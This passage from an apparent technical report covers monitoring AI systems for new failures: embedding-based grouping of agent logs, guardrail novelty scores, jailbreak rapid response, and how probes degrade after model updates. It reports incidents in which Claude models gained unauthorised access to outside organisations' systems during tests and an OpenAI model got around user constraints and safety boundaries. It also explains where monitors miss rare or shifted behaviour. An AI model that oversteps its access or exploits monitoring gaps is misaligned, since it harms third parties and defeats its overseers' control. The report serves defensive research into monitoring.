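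More recent tools apply the same idea to agents, whose records contain tool calls and error messages as well as conversation. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival that computes an embedding for every step an agent takes and groups the steps. A language model names each group after reading only a small sample from it. In the simplest version, each new step joins the nearest existing group, so a new kind of anomalous behaviour would be placed in an old group and missed unless someone rebuilt the groups or checked how far new steps lay from the group centres. Dar acknowledges that old categories can fit poorly when agents' behaviour changes.

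Grouping steps by their text also misses actions that are wrong only in context. Deleting a folder is normal if the user asked for it, but alarming if the user asked for a summary of its contents. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) therefore separates methods that look for explicit signals in the log from methods that check behaviour against the task, usually by having a language model read the log.

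One company has described a deployed system that does contain an offline anomaly detector. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail, a small language model that screens conversations for harmful content. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, explain how the company looks for kinds of harm that the guardrail has never learned. They give each conversation x a novelty score,

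s(x) = (1/10) × the sum over its 10 nearest training examples x′ of (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))),

where φ(x) is the embedding of x and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The score is high when even the nearest training examples are about something else. They set the threshold so that 1% of the training examples would exceed it if each were scored against the others. The system then groups the conversations above the threshold, and passes a group to human reviewers only once it has at least 30 members. The reviewers decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers discuss, or noise.

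The novelty score can be computed online, since it depends only on the case and a fixed dataset. The full system is an offline detector because it waits for 30 similar cases. Waiting makes a high false positive rate tolerable. If a million conversations a day resembled the training data, about 10,000 would still exceed the threshold (this report's calculation). That is far too many to read, but most of them should not form a large new group.

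Unlike a trusted set, the system's reference data include known harms as well as normal conversations, so the score measures whether a case is familiar, not whether it is safe. The system also uses only the text, not the model's activations, so it can't detect when a familiar-looking answer has an unusual cause. In practice it supplements human reports, which remain the main source of information. Ming and colleagues say that customers find most gaps of this kind, as when a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling.

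### From an offline finding to a real-time detector

Once reviewers have confirmed a group of anomalies, the developer can use its members as labelled examples to train a real-time detector, and the anomalous mode then becomes a known harm.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples a defender needs to block a new kind of jailbreak. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies to attack three language models, each protected by a classifier that screens prompts. The defender saw a few successful attacks of each kind, then had another language model generate roughly 1,000 variations on each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and used them to improve the defence. The researchers tested the improved defence on new attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions. For example, they tested a defence that had learned from messages in a Caesar cipher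 on messages in Morse code.

The best of five methods fine-tuned the classifier on the observed attacks, the variations and some harmless prompts. With one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% and that of altered versions by 93.6%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. In the two tests combined, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 12% when the variations were left out of the training data.

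One example is far fewer than the hundreds that some offline methods need to find a faint mode. But Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered, so their experiment starts after offline detection is complete. They also note that the approach may be inadequate in high-stakes cases, where a single harmful output can do great damage.

Ming and colleagues report newer results from a commercial product. Their process begins when reviewers confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples.

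1. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless ones cover the same topic, such as advice on avoiding gambling, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block the topic itself.
2. The system checks the examples and tries the current guardrail on them. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
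3. It trains a new guardrail from scratch on these and all the examples from earlier rounds.
4. It deploys the new version if it does well on the new threat and hasn't become much worse on the old ones. Otherwise it trains further or writes new examples.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. On false claims about territorial sovereignty, the guardrail's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 22 to 99 out of 100. These figures come from the company that makes the product.

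Suppose a new mode occurs 20 times a day, as in the earlier example, and every case lands in the same group. The group reaches 30 members after a day and a half, and about 13 more cases occur during a 16-hour round. The mode therefore occurs about 43 times before the new guardrail is ready (this report's calculation).

A developer could also try to skip the collection stage. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that uses an online anomaly detector to flag unfamiliar prompts one at a time, then trains further on them. In the paper's own tests on a series of jailbreaks, the guardrail reached its best performance after a median of two updates, compared with four for a standard guardrail trained the same way.

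When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six main threats, its detector never flagged two of them. Both were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so no single prompt looked unusual. Because the guardrail depends on the detector to find new threats, it never learned to block these two. Its F1 on the claims about sovereignty was 19. The comparison doesn't show that grouping would have found the same threats, because Ming and colleagues' own system started from examples that people had confirmed.

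They keep the human confirmation because a loop that retrained the model automatically on whatever looked new would let attackers choose its training data.

### How long developers took to find the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

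The search took two days, but the earliest cases had already gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The earlier formula for how often a mode occurs before the developer acts leaves out this kind of delay because it assumes that someone is looking. Anthropic concludes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it plans to expand continuous monitoring. The tests had run without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public models.

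The offline review was a search for evidence that a model had reached the internet, rather than anomaly detection. Knowing what to look for made it possible to find six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six belonged to one incident and the other two were each the only run of their kind, so a method that needs recurring anomalies would have had very few examples to use.

OpenAI, by contrast, was already monitoring its model when it discovered the problems. Its report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes unwanted behaviour by a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI observed the behaviour during limited internal use, after its pre-deployment tests had missed it. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor and restored limited access several weeks before the report appeared.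 The report does not date the individual incidents, so the delay between each one and its discovery is unknown.

The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions in a session as it develops, because actions that each look acceptable may together lead to something the user would not approve. It can pause the session and alert the user. Like offline methods, it evaluates a collection of steps, but it does so before the run ends. It checks for signs of a known type of failure, in which the model gets around a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

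To test the safeguards, OpenAI reran a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor and other changes caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI had used such incidents to design the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would handle new kinds of failure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* extended the concern to models still in development, saying that recent events had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring at every stage of training.

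### Storage, privacy and computing limits

Anthropic could find the April incidents in July only because it still had the records. Under a hypothetical 30-day retention limit, the search would have missed anything that happened before late June. Longer retention lets more cases of rare modes accumulate, but it also leaves more private information for someone to steal or misuse.

Storing activations for agents takes a lot of space. By the earlier estimate, the activations for one word take about 260 kilobytes. Saving one word's activations at each step of a 1,000-step run would therefore take 260 megabytes, and 100,000 such runs would fill 26 terabytes (this report's calculation). As before, the alternative that takes less space is to keep the text and the version of the model that produced it.

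Privacy rules can also hide small modes. *CLIOPATRA* explains that Clio removes groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or few users. If an analyst runs Clio every week, a mode that occurs 20 times a day would produce 140 conversations and could pass the first rule, but one that occurs once a day would produce seven, and Clio would discard it every time. The rule about users could remove a large group of harmful requests if they all came from one attacker. To find such cases, a developer needs a separate process with stricter limits on who may see the results.

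Dar argues that having a language model read every agent run is too expensive in a large deployment, and that reading a sample leaves gaps. With 20 anomalies among a million interactions, a random sample of 10,000 has only an 18% chance of including any of them (this report's calculation). Grouping runs by their embeddings covers all of them and costs much less, and the developer can then have the language model read selected groups. Once a team understands a failure, Taxi lets it write an automatic check, often a simple text search, for the same failure in later runs.

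### When the model changes

Developers often update a model while keeping its monitors. Duan (2026) tested this practice on two small open models in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* He trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and prompts the model should refuse. He then updated the models without changing the probes and counted how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

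Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, caused a drop that large in only about 2% of probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, did so in 43%. When Duan used LoRA to fine-tune a quantized model, the share was 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that detect prompts the model should refuse.

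The updated model usually still contained the information but represented it differently. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered most of their performance. A less demanding repair, which realigns the activations and needs no labels, worked in all 111 cases where he judged a repair necessary. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar AUROC losses after fine-tuning, roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on one small model. On that model, probes that described each case by its similarity to a set of reference inputs lost less than 0.05 on average. Both studies used models far smaller than those the large companies deploy.

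These results are for probes, which learn from labels and respond only to movement along their own direction. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance responds to movement in any direction, so an update may affect it more. In the example with 4,096 features, suppose an update moves the average activation by 0.2 standard deviations in every direction. The average D² of normal cases would rise by about 164, more than four times as much as the anomaly adds. A threshold that used to flag 1% of normal cases would then flag about 30% (this report's calculation).

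The developer can run the trusted inputs through the updated model and refit the detector. To do this, the developer must have kept the inputs, not just their activations, and must check again that the model's behaviour on them is normal, because people made that judgement about the old model. If fine-tuning has introduced a fault that shows up on some of the trusted inputs, the refitted detector will learn the fault as normal. Comparing the two versions' answers and reviewing the inputs where they differ would catch some of these faults, but would miss any that change the reason for an answer without changing the answer.

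Monitors that don't use activations also need upkeep. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) presents a detector for developers without access to a model's internals, and finds that they must recalibrate it for each deployment. Sangfor recomputes the threshold for its novelty score whenever it retrains the guardrail, so that a threat the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new.

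An update in the middle of a collection period also complicates offline detection. Each half of the log then comes from a different version of the model, and the largest difference between the log and the trusted set may simply be due to the update. The developer can avoid this by recording which version produced each output and comparing each part of the log with trusted activations from the same version, but this makes each batch smaller. If a company updates its model every two weeks, a mode that needs two months of data to stand out in the activations may never do so.
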